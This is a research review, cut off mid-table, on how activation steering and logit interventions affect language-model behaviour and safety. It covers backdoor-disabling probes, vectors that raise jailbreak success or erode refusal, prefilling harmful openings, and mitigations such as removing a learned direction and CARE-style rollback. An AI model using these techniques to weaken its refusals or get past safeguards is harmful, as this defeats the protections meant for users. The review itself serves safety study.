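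The researchers took one steering direction from a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations. They built the probe from six questions in an Anthropic post on detecting models with hidden bad behaviour. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor throughout a model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user who suspects a backdoor normally doesn't know the trigger. The researchers also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.

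Without the random directions, a researcher could easily have credited the probe with any success it had, because a large enough push in almost any direction might stop a backdoor by disrupting the model. Raj's vectors passed a stricter version of this check. For each chosen setting, Raj drew random directions and scaled them until they changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same KL divergence as the real vector. These random directions had almost no average effect on the target behaviour. This shows that the direction mattered for the behaviour, but not how much of the lost accuracy any vector of that strength would have caused.

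Steering can also fail to have its intended effect on written answers. Raj had GPT-5.6 Sol score answers to 24 prompts per behaviour from 0 to 4, using steering settings that had passed the three-point limit. Steering against sycophancy lowered its score from 2.29 to 1.35, and steering towards it raised the score to 2.77. Refusal scored 2.62 without steering, 2.25 when steered down and 2.51 when steered up, so steering meant to increase refusal didn't increase it. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether steered up or down. No one compared the judge's scores with human ones, but the difference between the behaviours is large enough to matter.

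Those averages leave out the worst failures. In 12 of 288 sets of answers, at least one answer still hadn't ended after 4,096 tokens, and Raj removed the whole set before scoring. All 12 sets came from Llama 3.1, seven when it was steered away from refusal and five when it was steered towards hallucination. Excluding unfinished answers is reasonable when measuring how sycophantic the finished ones are, but a developer would have to count them as failures.

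Answer length can also distort comparisons. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) examined honesty and compassion in Qwen3.6-27B, with steering at layer 32. In the compassion test, the ordinary, well-behaved model's answers averaged several hundred tokens, while steered answers were far shorter. The study therefore compared activations over only the first 50 tokens. A short answer has fewer chances to become incoherent, but it may also leave out most of what the user needed.

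Questionnaires are an easy way to check a model's character, but steering can change the answers without changing what the model does. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open-weight models with the same vectors at the same strength while the models either described their attitude to risk or performed risk-taking tasks. They compared nine ways of making the vectors. The directions that changed the descriptions were largely separate from those that changed the behaviour. If the same is true of safety traits, a steered model that describes itself as more cautious may act as it did before.

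### Other inputs and other models

Raj's average effects carried over well to new questions of the same kind. The gains on the questions used for selection and on new ones had a rank correlation of 0.945 and averaged 0.125 and 0.124. This is useful to a developer who cares about average behaviour, but it doesn't show what happens to a particular input. An average gain of 0.124 could come from every input gaining that amount, or from 60% of inputs gaining 0.30 while the other 40% lost 0.14.

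In 2024, Tan, Chanin and colleagues found that this kind of variation was common. For some behaviours, a steering vector had only a weak effect on many inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. A year later, in *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tried three existing intervention methods on up to 36 models. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. Both studies are older than most of the models in use today, but newer results are similar. Bigelow and colleagues found no clear effect in phi-4-mini-instruct from a method that worked on four other models.

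Steering is also weaker on subjects other than the one used to make the vector. Raj made one sycophancy vector from questions about language technology and another from political questions, and tested each on the other subject. The behaviour moved in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, and the change was statistically clear in 9. Where steering had a clear effect on the vector's own subject, the effect on the other subject was typically a little under half as large.

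Strong steering can make a model sensitive to differences unrelated to the input. The anonymous *Neuron Persona Library* describes pushing each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons up and down, one at a time, and asking the model "Who are you?" The most probable token was always chosen, which should give the same answer every time. Yet under strong pushes, about a third of replies changed when the same request ran in a different batch, the group of requests that a computer processes together. Batches affect tiny rounding errors, which can change the chosen token when two are almost equally probable. Claims to another identity were more stable than the wording: of 580 replies in which the model clearly made such a claim, 536 did so again in three different batch arrangements.

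### One vector, four behaviours

Developers who tune steering strength usually assume that a steering vector represents one concept and that the strength controls how much the model expresses it. This assumption comes from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents each concept as a direction in activation space. Under this hypothesis, a longer vector means a more intense or more certain concept, and adding two vectors combines their concepts.

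Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed counterexamples to both assumptions. Hewitt trained the vectors by gradient descent, rather than averaging activations, to make the desired responses more probable, with a penalty based on KL divergence. One vector, v, was trained on four tasks, including writing with negative sentiment. Adding v at strengths α₁, α₂, α₃ and α₄ steered the model toward a different task each time, and only that task.

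With Hewitt's vector, the first three behaviours appear and then vanish as the steering strength increases. The straight-line formula of Bigelow and colleagues doesn't allow this. It gives a concept's log-odds for a given prompt as a·m + b, where m is the steering strength, so the log-odds either always rise or always fall with m. A behaviour that is absent without steering and appears at a moderate strength should therefore become more likely at higher strengths. Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on other vectors within a limited range of strengths, so this result doesn't refute it in general.

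In the other experiment, Hewitt trained the vector v₁ for one task and v₂ for another. Each worked alone, but v₁ + v₂ steered the model towards a third task unrelated to either. A developer who tests a vector for honesty and a vector for politeness separately therefore can't be sure how the model will behave with both.

One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are artificial, because an optimiser that can set thousands of numbers freely may find odd directions that averaging activations would never produce. Hewitt answers that a difference of averages is also unnatural, and that trained vectors steer better while preserving quality. Anyone who thinks that only some vectors are natural should define "natural" and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples.

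Hewitt deliberately trained for the effect, so the experiments show that such vectors exist but not how often one arises by accident. Ordinary sweeps like those of Eshraghi and colleagues give orderly results for the behaviour they measure, but they would usually miss an unrelated behaviour at a higher or lower strength because nobody was testing for it. The reply that such vectors are artificial is also less reassuring for developers who train their vectors, as Xu and colleagues did with SPLIT, than for those who use differences of means.

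A test therefore covers only the steering strength tested. Good behaviour at strengths 1 and 3 doesn't guarantee good behaviour at 2, and halving the strength of a vector that causes trouble isn't necessarily safer. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the usual way of setting strengths as ad hoc and its results as brittle. Hewitt's results suggest that even carefully tuning the strength for one behaviour isn't enough. The final setting needs its own broad evaluation, and so does every combination of vectors.

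Relative strength also varies when the strength is fixed, because activations differ in length from token to token. A vector of length 10 is a quarter as long as an activation of length 40 but an eighth as long as one of length 80. Hewitt's four behaviours must occur at strengths far enough apart that this variation doesn't turn one into another. In other cases, the model might switch behaviours without the developer changing any setting.

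The cosine similarity between two steering vectors only roughly predicts how they interact. Raj steered each of the seven behaviours while measuring the other six, at seven depths in all four models. The correlation between the vectors' similarity and the resulting change was 0.29. It fell to 0.04 when Raj compared only the absolute values, so similarity weakly predicted the direction of a side effect and barely predicted its size.

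### Compared with a prompt or fine-tuning

A developer can often get the same behaviour by prompting for it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) was the first large comparison of prompting with other steering methods, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Prompting steered the models better than every other method tested, and fine-tuning came second. Sparse autoencoders, which many researchers had hoped would provide precise controls, were not competitive.

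Later work has narrowed some of these gaps. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found in *Steering LLMs?* that sparse autoencoders could come close to the benchmark's LoRA fine-tuning result if researchers used labelled examples to choose and name the features. Poor feature selection had apparently caused much of the earlier failure. However, relying on labels removes part of the original appeal of sparse autoencoders, which is that they learn features without them.

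Prompting no longer always beats steering, and which works better seems to depend on the task. Zhu and Zhu compared the two on Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models of 7 and 32 billion. Prompts did well at controlling sentiment and politeness, and at making a model put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a box. Steering gave stronger control on safety and on the opposite formatting task, giving the answer in plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that these models already tend to box their answers, so a prompt for plain text has to overcome that tendency, while a prompt for a box goes along with it. Safety prompts may face the same difficulty when a model is inclined to comply with a harmful request.

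Eshraghi and colleagues also found that steering a random share of tokens could beat a carefully written prompt. It did so in five of six combinations of model and task, all except sadness in Gemma-2 2B. But both models seem to be base versions, not trained to follow instructions, so a page of rules was probably a weak baseline. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven types of question, and found that a prompt did relatively well on two types and worse than steering on the other five. Strong steering also made fluency and formatting worse in that study.

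These comparisons are fair only when the methods reduce ability equally, because strong steering can always look more effective than a prompt if the score ignores the lost ability. Zhu and Zhu plotted control against ability. They found that brief steering remained competitive with prompting, while steering every token usually reduced ability more than brief steering did. Xu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in fine-tuning when they scaled up weight edits.

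Steering vectors may not need training of their own. When a neuron in a language model fires, it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how strongly it fires. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons' vectors to steer open-weight models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that activated them most, automatically generated descriptions of them and their effects on the output. Steering with the chosen neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

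If that holds up across more behaviours, it removes much of the work of making a vector, but a developer would still have to find a safe strength. *Neuron Persona Library* started each push at 1.25 times the typical length of the activations and tried up to three weaker settings whenever the reply was incoherent. It needed more than a million retries for 884,736 pushes, so at least a third of the pushes must have produced incoherent replies at full strength. The pushes were very strong and covered every neuron in the model, most of them unsuitable for any particular purpose.

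## Can steering one behaviour weaken other safety behaviour?

A steered model can write fluently and keep its scores on ability tests while becoming more likely to help with harmful requests. This can happen even if the steering vector has no obvious connection to harm, because different behaviours overlap in activation space.

### Why one vector moves several behaviours

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction, the difference of means between harmful and harmless requests. Suppose r is that direction, scaled to length 1, and the model refuses whenever the activation's component along r is above some threshold. Steering with a vector v at strength m changes that component by

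m·(v·r) = m·|v|·cos(v, r)

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Steering with any vector that isn't at right angles to r therefore moves the model towards refusal or away from it. If v has length 10 and a cosine of −0.2 with r, steering at strength 1 lowers the component along r by 2. The model still refuses a plainly harmful request that was 5 above the threshold. But a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's safety training, might leave the same request only 1 above the threshold, and then the steered model complies.

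Two directions in a model are unlikely to be at exact right angles. A space of 3,584 dimensions has room for only 3,584 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model probably represents far more concepts than that, so some of its directions have to overlap. Researchers call this superposition. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) suggests it only as a hypothesis for the side effects of steering, because confirming it would require isolating the shared components in a full-size model. Overlap can also come from the examples used to make the vector. Answers that flatter a user also tend to do what the user asks, so a vector for sycophancy may also encode some compliance.

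### Safe on ordinary tests, weaker under attack

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) define specificity as the degree to which steering changes only the behaviour it targets, and they distinguish three kinds. Steering has general specificity if it leaves fluency and unrelated abilities intact. It has control specificity if it preserves closely related behaviour, so that a model steered to refuse fewer harmless requests still refuses harmful ones. It has robustness specificity if that related behaviour also persists when conditions change, for example when a harmful request includes a jailbreak.

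One study tested five steering methods on four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The first test was meant to reduce over-refusal, such as refusing to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. With a difference-of-means vector, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 58% of a hard set of harmless requests, up from 43%. Its fluency and its scores on general knowledge and mathematics did not change significantly. On plainly harmful requests, its safety score (one minus the harmfulness that a classifier assigned to its answers) fell from 0.97 to 0.93. With jailbreaks added, the score fell from 0.55 to 0.27.

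Every method lowered the score under jailbreaks in every model. The drops were 0.19 to 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.05 to 0.18 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.08 to 0.15 in Llama-3.2-3B and 0.10 to 0.16 in Gemma-2-2B. These results come from vectors that Goyal and Daumé designed to preserve refusal, either by including refusals of harmful requests among the examples or by removing the part of the vector that overlapped with justified refusal. Vectors without this protection did about as badly.

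The good results on ordinary harmful requests partly reflect how Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strength. They picked the value that gave the largest gap between compliance with harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones, so the chosen settings were bound to do fairly well on that test. They did not use jailbreaks to make this choice. A developer who tunes a vector on a standard set of harmful requests and then tests it on similar requests would get flattering results for the same reason.

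Goyal and Daumé also plotted the activations for each kind of request. Harmful requests with jailbreaks lay close to harmless requests, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests would also affect the jailbroken ones. This fits the threshold example, although a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the information in an activation.

Their second case concerned answers that ignore the text a user supplies. They altered passages to contradict what the models had learned, for example naming Duke instead of Arkansas as the winner of a 1994 basketball championship. They then steered the models to answer from the passage. In Qwen2.5-7B, a difference-of-means vector raised the share of answers that matched the altered passage from 55% to 80%. The model's accuracy without any passage barely changed, from 42% to 40%, but it fell from 25% to 4% when the passage was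 on a related subject and didn't contain the answer.

Unlike the first failure, this one is mostly the vector's intended effect. The vector made the model rely on the supplied text, whether or not the text was relevant. Separating concepts better wouldn't fix that, because relying on the text is wrong for some inputs.

### Vectors made from harmless data

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, built two steering vectors from data that contained no harmful requests. The compliance vector came from 100 ordinary instructions, each paired with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer. The JSON vector came from 400 requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a structured data format. Both worked as intended on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it. The compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless requests, from 18% to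 1% in Gemma, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON by 6 to 13 percentage points.

Xiong and colleagues then gave the models 400 harmful requests without jailbreaks. With the compliance vector, Llama-3-8B-Instruct fulfilled 38.5% of them, up from 2%. The model had refused only 2% of harmless requests before steering, so the developer would have gained two percentage points of helpfulness in return. With the JSON vector, Llama-2-7B-Chat fulfilled 11.5% of the harmful requests, up from 0%.

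Steering also made jailbreaks more effective. One automated attack succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat on 77% of the requests without steering, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. Success rates for two other attacks rose by 4 to 14 percentage points, but these were tested on only 50 requests, where 4 points is a difference of two answers. The ICML 2026 version of *Steering Externalities* extends the finding to vectors meant to improve truthfulness and reasoning.

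The JSON result is more surprising than the compliance result, because a compliance vector is meant to suppress refusals and only does so too widely. Xiong and colleagues explain both results by steering's effect on the first few words of the answer. They compared the steered and unsteered models' next-token probabilities at each position in 125 harmful answers written by another model, and the KL divergence was largest at the first few tokens. If steering makes the model less likely to open with a refusal, the rest of the answer tends to follow from the opening it produces instead. The idea comes from Qi and colleagues, who proposed in 2024 that a model's safety behaviour is concentrated in the first few tokens of its answer.

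They also report that steering moved about 60% of harmful requests to the "harmless" side of a line drawn on a t-SNE map of the activations. That evidence is weaker because t-SNE distorts distances to fit many dimensions onto a page, and because the model doesn't use the line.

In a preliminary test, mixing harmful requests into the data for the compliance vector made the steered models more resistant, including to jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé saw no such benefit from a similar step. The two groups used different models and built their vectors differently, so it's unclear when this remedy works.

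### Does overlap with refusal predict the damage?

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested the geometric explanation directly. They made difference-of-means vectors for nine traits, such as sycophancy, openness and a wish to survive, and used them to steer six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They then measured what share of 100 harmful requests succeeded, both alone and with two simple kinds of jailbreak.

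Without jailbreaks, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With jailbreaks, some vectors raised it by up to 57 points and others lowered it by up to 50. A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of how steering towards it would affect safety. Steering towards sycophancy made the models easier to attack, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems or opposition to LGBTQ rights made them harder to attack.

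The vectors' overlap with the refusal direction was a much better guide. Those that raised the success rate generally had a negative cosine with it, and those that lowered the rate had a positive one. For each model, Li and colleagues fitted a straight line:

change in success rate per unit of steering strength = γ₀ + γ₁·cos(v, r)

With the jailbreak that gave the clearest effects, the cosine between a trait's steering vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation between traits in five of the six models. In Qwen2.5-14B, γ₁ was about −181, so a vector with a cosine of −0.1 would raise the jailbreak's success rate by about 18 percentage points more per unit of strength than a vector at right angles to refusal, or 27 points more at the highest strength tested. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, did not show this relationship with that jailbreak, but did in the other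 two conditions.

The same overlap predicted changes in how often the models refused harmless requests. A vector for self-awareness, which pointed away from refusal, reduced these false refusals in the Qwen models, while the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights sharply increased them. Anyone who measured only successful attacks would see the second vector as a safety improvement.

Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap, because γ₁ was steeper in them. But the cosine ignores the vector's length, which also affects the shift along the refusal direction, so γ₁ may have been steeper because the larger models had longer vectors.

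If overlap with r causes the damage, removing it from the vector should prevent the damage. Li and colleagues subtracted the overlapping part:

v′ = v − (v·r)·r

The new vector is at right angles to r, yet in the five larger models its average effect on the success rate, in either direction, was only about 15% to 25% smaller than the original vector's. In Qwen2.5-14B with the clearest jailbreak, the average change fell from 20.6 percentage points to 17.4. The cosine with r predicts the damage well, but the component along r accounts for only a small part of it.

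Li and colleagues offer two explanations. Refusal may depend on several directions, as other researchers have found, so a vector at right angles to one can still overlap with the rest. Later layers may also turn part of the remaining vector back into a change along r. In either case, the cosine could be a good predictor because vectors that oppose one refusal direction tend to oppose the others too.

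### Side effects beyond refusal

Siu and colleagues looked at a wider range of behaviour. Their benchmark, first released as SteeringControl and now called SteeringSafety, covers nine areas with 18 sets of questions, including refusal, bias, hallucination, moral judgement and manipulative ways of dealing with users. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with five methods to remove refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias, and measured everything else. They call the amount of unintended change entanglement:

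entanglement = √(average of the squared changes on all other question sets)

If scores on three other sets change by 0, 0.02 and −0.30, entanglement, the root mean square of these changes, is about 0.17. Squaring gives large changes most of the weight and treats improvements and losses alike, so a high value means that the model changed, not necessarily that it got worse.

Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2%. Social behaviour was the most vulnerable and worsened by up to 76%. Removing refusal, for example, consistently made the models more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations. The effects on toxicity and moral judgement ranged from severe in Llama to negligible in Qwen.

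Steering models to hallucinate less also shifted their answers on political questions by up to 28% to the left or 25% to the right, depending on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, one attempt to stop the model contradicting its source text left it partly compliant with harmful requests, more openly biased and worse at moral judgement. This happened even with conditional steering, which acts only on selected prompts.

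The side effects of steering depend on the method as well as the goal. Siu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B to reduce one kind of hallucination, unsupported claims. One method also reduced the other kind, contradictions of the source, while another method increased it. They did not test steering towards refusal, because earlier work had found that it makes models refuse everything. Their refusal results therefore cover only the effects of removing a safeguard, and strengthening it may have different effects.

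### Can side effects be forecast?

A developer can't test every behaviour for every vector, so predicting side effects before steering would be useful. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (August 2026) tries to do this for 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The researchers first measured the side effects of steering. They steered each behaviour at five strengths on 96 prompts, with four answers each time, for a total of about 128,000 answers per model. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, usually from 1 to 4. The results form a cross-effect matrix, where each row is a steered behaviour, each column is a measured one, and each entry is how fast the measured score changes as the steering gets stronger.

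Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically clear effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The typical effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and a few were larger than one point. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007. The study limited steering strengths so that the text's perplexity rose by at most 20%, so these effects occurred while text quality was still good.

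Many of the side effects came from a single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, which explained about 64% of the variation in the matrix. Steering Gemma-3-4B for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, probably in large part through this pattern, while steering it to detect harmful intent changed only 9. The smaller number is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of safety vector in one small model.

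The matrix of side effects is asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with clear effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. The cosine between two steering vectors is the same in either order, so it can't correctly predict both effects in such a pair. For behaviours left out of the fit, the cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refined versions explained 23%.

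The forecasting method replaces the cosine with two tools that the researchers trained on 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary, unsteered answers per model. One is a probe rⱼ for each behaviour j, which estimates the behaviour's score from the activation at a later layer. The other is a matrix W, which estimates the activation at that later layer from the activation at the steered layer, four or five layers earlier. The forecast effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

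(W·vᵢ)·rⱼ

The method multiplies the steering vector by the matrix to estimate its effect after the later layers, then uses the probe to measure how much of behaviour j the result contains. Suppose activations have only two numbers, the steering vector for brevity is (1, 0) and the probe for refusal is (0, 1). These vectors are at right angles, so their cosine is zero, which implies no side effect. But if the layers between them turn (x, y) into (x, y − 0.5x), the brevity vector becomes (1, −0.5), and the method forecasts less refusal. A refusal vector of (0, 1) stays unchanged and has no effect on a brevity probe of (1, 0). The method can therefore forecast that steering one behaviour affects another without forecasting the reverse.

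For the tenth of side effects that it forecast to be largest, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would rise or fall in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Its rankings of side effects had average correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured rankings, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the plain cosine. Repeating the measurement would give a correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9, so the method does not predict most of the pattern. Knowing which behaviours are easy to move in general was a better way to find the largest side effects than using the method.

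These results all depend on the judge model's scores. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but when one of the researchers rated answers blind, their ratings agreed with the judge model's well enough to meet the study's standard for only 4 of 15 behaviours.

### Why the two studies disagree

The forecasting study also found that the cosine with the refusal direction in Gemma-3-4B didn't predict the effect on refusal. The apparent conflict with Li and colleagues may come from a difference in what was measured. They counted successful attacks, many of them with jailbreaks, while the forecasting study scored answers to ordinary and borderline prompts. A small shift along the refusal direction could change whether the model refuses a request near the threshold but have no effect on its response to a request for help with code.

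Li and colleagues also picked the refusal direction that controlled refusal best in each model, and fitted each line to nine vectors without holding any out to test the fit. The forecasting study tested far more vectors, and its main figures for the cosine come from behaviours left out of the fit. Model size may matter too, since the refusal check failed in a 4-billion-parameter model and Li and colleagues' main relationship did not hold in a 3-billion-parameter one.

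A strongly negative cosine similarity with the refusal direction is a good reason to test a steering vector more carefully, but a cosine near zero is no evidence that the vector is safe. In Li and colleagues' experiment, vectors they had made exactly perpendicular to the refusal direction kept most of their effect on attacks.

### Can developers remove the safety cost?

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, argue that most of the damage comes from a part of the steering vector that contributes little to the intended steering. Removing the known refusal direction from the vector had little effect, so they used training to find a better direction, u, to remove. Their method subtracts the vector's component along u and then rescales the vector to its original length. The training adjusts u to keep the steered model at least as likely as the unsteered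 model to refuse harmful requests, as measured by typical refusal words in the first four tokens.

Training places two limits on the edited vector. On prompts related to the target trait, it must produce nearly the same next-token probabilities as the original vector. On harmless prompts, it must not make refusal words more likely than they are without steering. Whenever the vector breaks a limit, training gives that limit more weight.

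Li and Kasneci tested steering vectors for accepting correction, seeking power and self-awareness in three models. They used plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak, three of which were absent from training. The table gives the average success rate at steering strength 1, with the highest rate for any combination of trait and attack in brackets.

| Vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
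|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

The improvement carried over to the jailbreaks that were absent from training, which suggests the method doesn't just block particular attacks. The edited vectors also kept most of their intended effect. On average, their effect on the target trait was 105% of the original vectors' effect in Qwen2.5-7B, 113% in Llama-3.1-8B and 88% in Qwen2.5-14B. In Qwen2.5-14B, it fell to about 75% when steering towards the trait.

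Even with the edited vectors, Llama-3.1-8B was slightly easier to attack than without steering. On borderline harmless requests, the edited vectors caused up to 4.2 percentage points more false refusals than the originals, although the rate was never more than 3.2 points above that of the unsteered model. Each vector also needs its own training, which took 90 to 120 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. Li and Kasneci also averaged the directions learned for the three traits and removed the result from a sycophancy vector, but attacks on Qwen2.5-7B still succeeded 4.7 points more often than without steering, compared with 10.6 points before the removal.

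The harmful and useful parts are also less cleanly separated than the main results suggest. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing one learned direction left the full effect of a power-seeking vector intact, but removing two cut it by more than half. In Llama-3.1-8B, training without either limit made successful attacks slightly rarer still, but raised false refusals by 50 points. The separation therefore depends in large part on the limits.

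In the two Qwen models, attacks succeeded less often with the edited vectors than with no steering. Removing a harmful component would explain a return to the unsteered rate, but not a drop below it. The training rewards any increase in refusal on harmful requests, so the edited vectors probably also act as a mild safety intervention. This is useful to a developer, but it weakens the evidence that the original damage came from a separable part of the vectors.

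A vector meant to reduce refusals, like those of Goyal and Daumé or the compliance vector of Xiong and colleagues, would be a harder test of the method. Self-awareness and power-seeking can change without any change in refusal, but reducing over-refusal means changing refusal itself. The method would have to separate unjustified refusals from justified ones, and jailbreaks work by making that distinction hard for the model.

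## What do logit changes made for safety do to the text that follows?

Unlike steering, a logit change does not alter the model's activations for a given text, so it can affect later text in only two ways. The same rule may change the logits again at later tokens, and the tokens already chosen under that rule stay in the context.

### Fixed biases on listed words

The simplest method applies a fixed bias to a list of tokens, such as a large negative bias on words that occur in dangerous instructions. Suppose the model is about to name an ingredient and gives the banned name a probability of 60%, a synonym 30%, and words that would change the subject 10%. The ban preserves the ratio between the other two options, so the synonym rises to 75% and a change of subject to only 25%. If the model picks the synonym, it continues with the same instructions, because the ban doesn't change the earlier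 text that made that subject likely.

Banning a list of words also blocks their harmless uses. *STEER-Away* (Trache, 2026), a bachelor's thesis on toxic language, gives the example of a patient who needs explicit words for body parts to describe symptoms. If a ban forces the model to use vaguer words, its later advice has to build on that description.

A positive bias on refusal words is risky because it acts at every position. In the earlier example, a bias of 5 raised a token's probability from 0.0001 to about 0.015. If that token is "sorry", its chance of appearing at least once in 100 tokens rises from 1% to about 77%. It could easily land in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and the model would have to continue from there. Limiting the bias to the start of the answer avoids this, but works only if a few forced words are enough to change the rest.

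### Why the first words matter most

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested the effect of forcing answers to open with a refusal. They used the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which have had no safety training. Without a forced opening, the models gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of 330 harmful requests, respectively. The rates fell to 16.4% and 8.7% when the researchers made every answer begin with "I cannot", and to 2.1% and 1.0% when they used "I apologize, but I cannot".

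The models would rarely have chosen these openings, but they continued them sensibly. As Qi and colleagues point out, people who write that they can't do something don't usually go on to do it, and the models had learned this pattern in pretraining. The text that follows an improbable token can therefore still be of a familiar kind.

Safety training seems to rely on the same pattern. Qi and colleagues compared base models with their safety-trained versions on a set of harmful answers. The KL divergence between their next-token probabilities was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

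They suggest two reasons for this. First, people who write training examples seldom refuse halfway through a harmful answer. Second, in reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so there is nothing further to penalise.

The pattern can also make models less safe. When the researchers started the safety-trained models' answers with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful answers rose with the number of tokens supplied, from near zero to over 50%.

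### Subtracting a second model's logits

In a pilot study of safety decoding, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, used contrastive decoding, which subtracts the logits of a second model that behaves badly:

new logits = l − α·l_unsafe

Here l comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and l_unsafe from a version without its safety training, which the researchers also prompted to ignore moral and legal limits. They raised α from 0 to 1 and used a classifier to count harmful answers. To measure quality, they had GPT-4o compare each answer with one that GPT-4o had written.

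The share of harmful answers fell from 12.28% to 6.55%. On requests the model had answered safely without intervention, its quality score fell from 64.5 to nearly zero. The classifier is instructed not to count vague answers as harmful, so some of the apparent safety gain may come from text too broken to be classified as harmful.

Hu and colleagues conclude that intervening on every token of every answer does too much damage, but their formula probably explains much of the collapse. On harmless requests, the two models should agree about most tokens. Where their logits are equal, the formula gives (1 − α)·l, which is the same as sampling at a temperature of 1/(1 − α). Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a higher value makes the choice of token more random. The temperature is 2 at α = 0.5 and 4 at α = 0.75. At α = 1, all the logits are zero and every token in the vocabulary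 is equally likely. In practice the models differ slightly, so the choice depends on those differences and hardly at all on which words make sense.

Other formulas don't have this problem. Trache used Llama 3.1 8B with different prompts in place of separate models, and compared two rules:

new logits = l + α·(l − l_toxic)

new logits = l + α·(l_respectful − l_toxic)

Both methods leave the logits unchanged wherever the versions agree. At α = 2.2, more than twice the highest strength in the *CARE* pilot, accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 70.6% to 68.5% with subtraction alone and to 70.2% with the respectful version added. Multiple-choice tests can miss damage to written answers, but the perplexity of the model's answers also stayed close to normal.

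Hu and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. They tried another method, which adds a safety score to the ten most probable tokens and excludes the rest. When they applied it throughout every answer at its highest strength, the quality score was 53.12, and 11.59% of answers were still harmful.

Trache also tested whether the style changed as intended, by comparing the toxicity scores of the model's answer to each prompt with those of an answer that the user had accepted. At α = 2.2, subtraction reduced the average distance between the scores by 9.6%, and the rule with a respectful version reduced it by 12.7%. At α = 0.25, however, subtraction increased the distance by 15.3% and the other rule increased it by 8.7%.

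One of the thesis's examples shows that an unwanted idea can remain even when the wording changes. Asked why fat people are so lazy, the model with subtraction alone said the claim might rest on stereotypes, but then offered explanations such as fatigue and inactivity. The tone was no longer hostile, but the answer partly accepted the premise. With the respectful version added, the model replied that people have their own reasons for being active or inactive.

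### Going back and rewriting

The full *CARE* method intervenes only when a guard model, here the same classifier, finds harmful content. The system withholds the latest 40 tokens of the answer from the user, and the guard model checks the answer every 20 tokens. If the guard model finds harmful content, the system deletes the 40 tokens, restores the model's key-value cache to its earlier state, and writes a replacement using an intervention. It makes up to five attempts.

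The replacement can come from contrastive decoding or from a method that Hu and colleagues call introspection. In introspection, the model receives the request and its own faulty answer, and has to write a short self-criticism that begins "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The self-criticism becomes the replacement, and the model continues from there.

| Method | Harmful answers | Quality score |
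|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding on every token (α = 1) | 6.55% | 0.01 |
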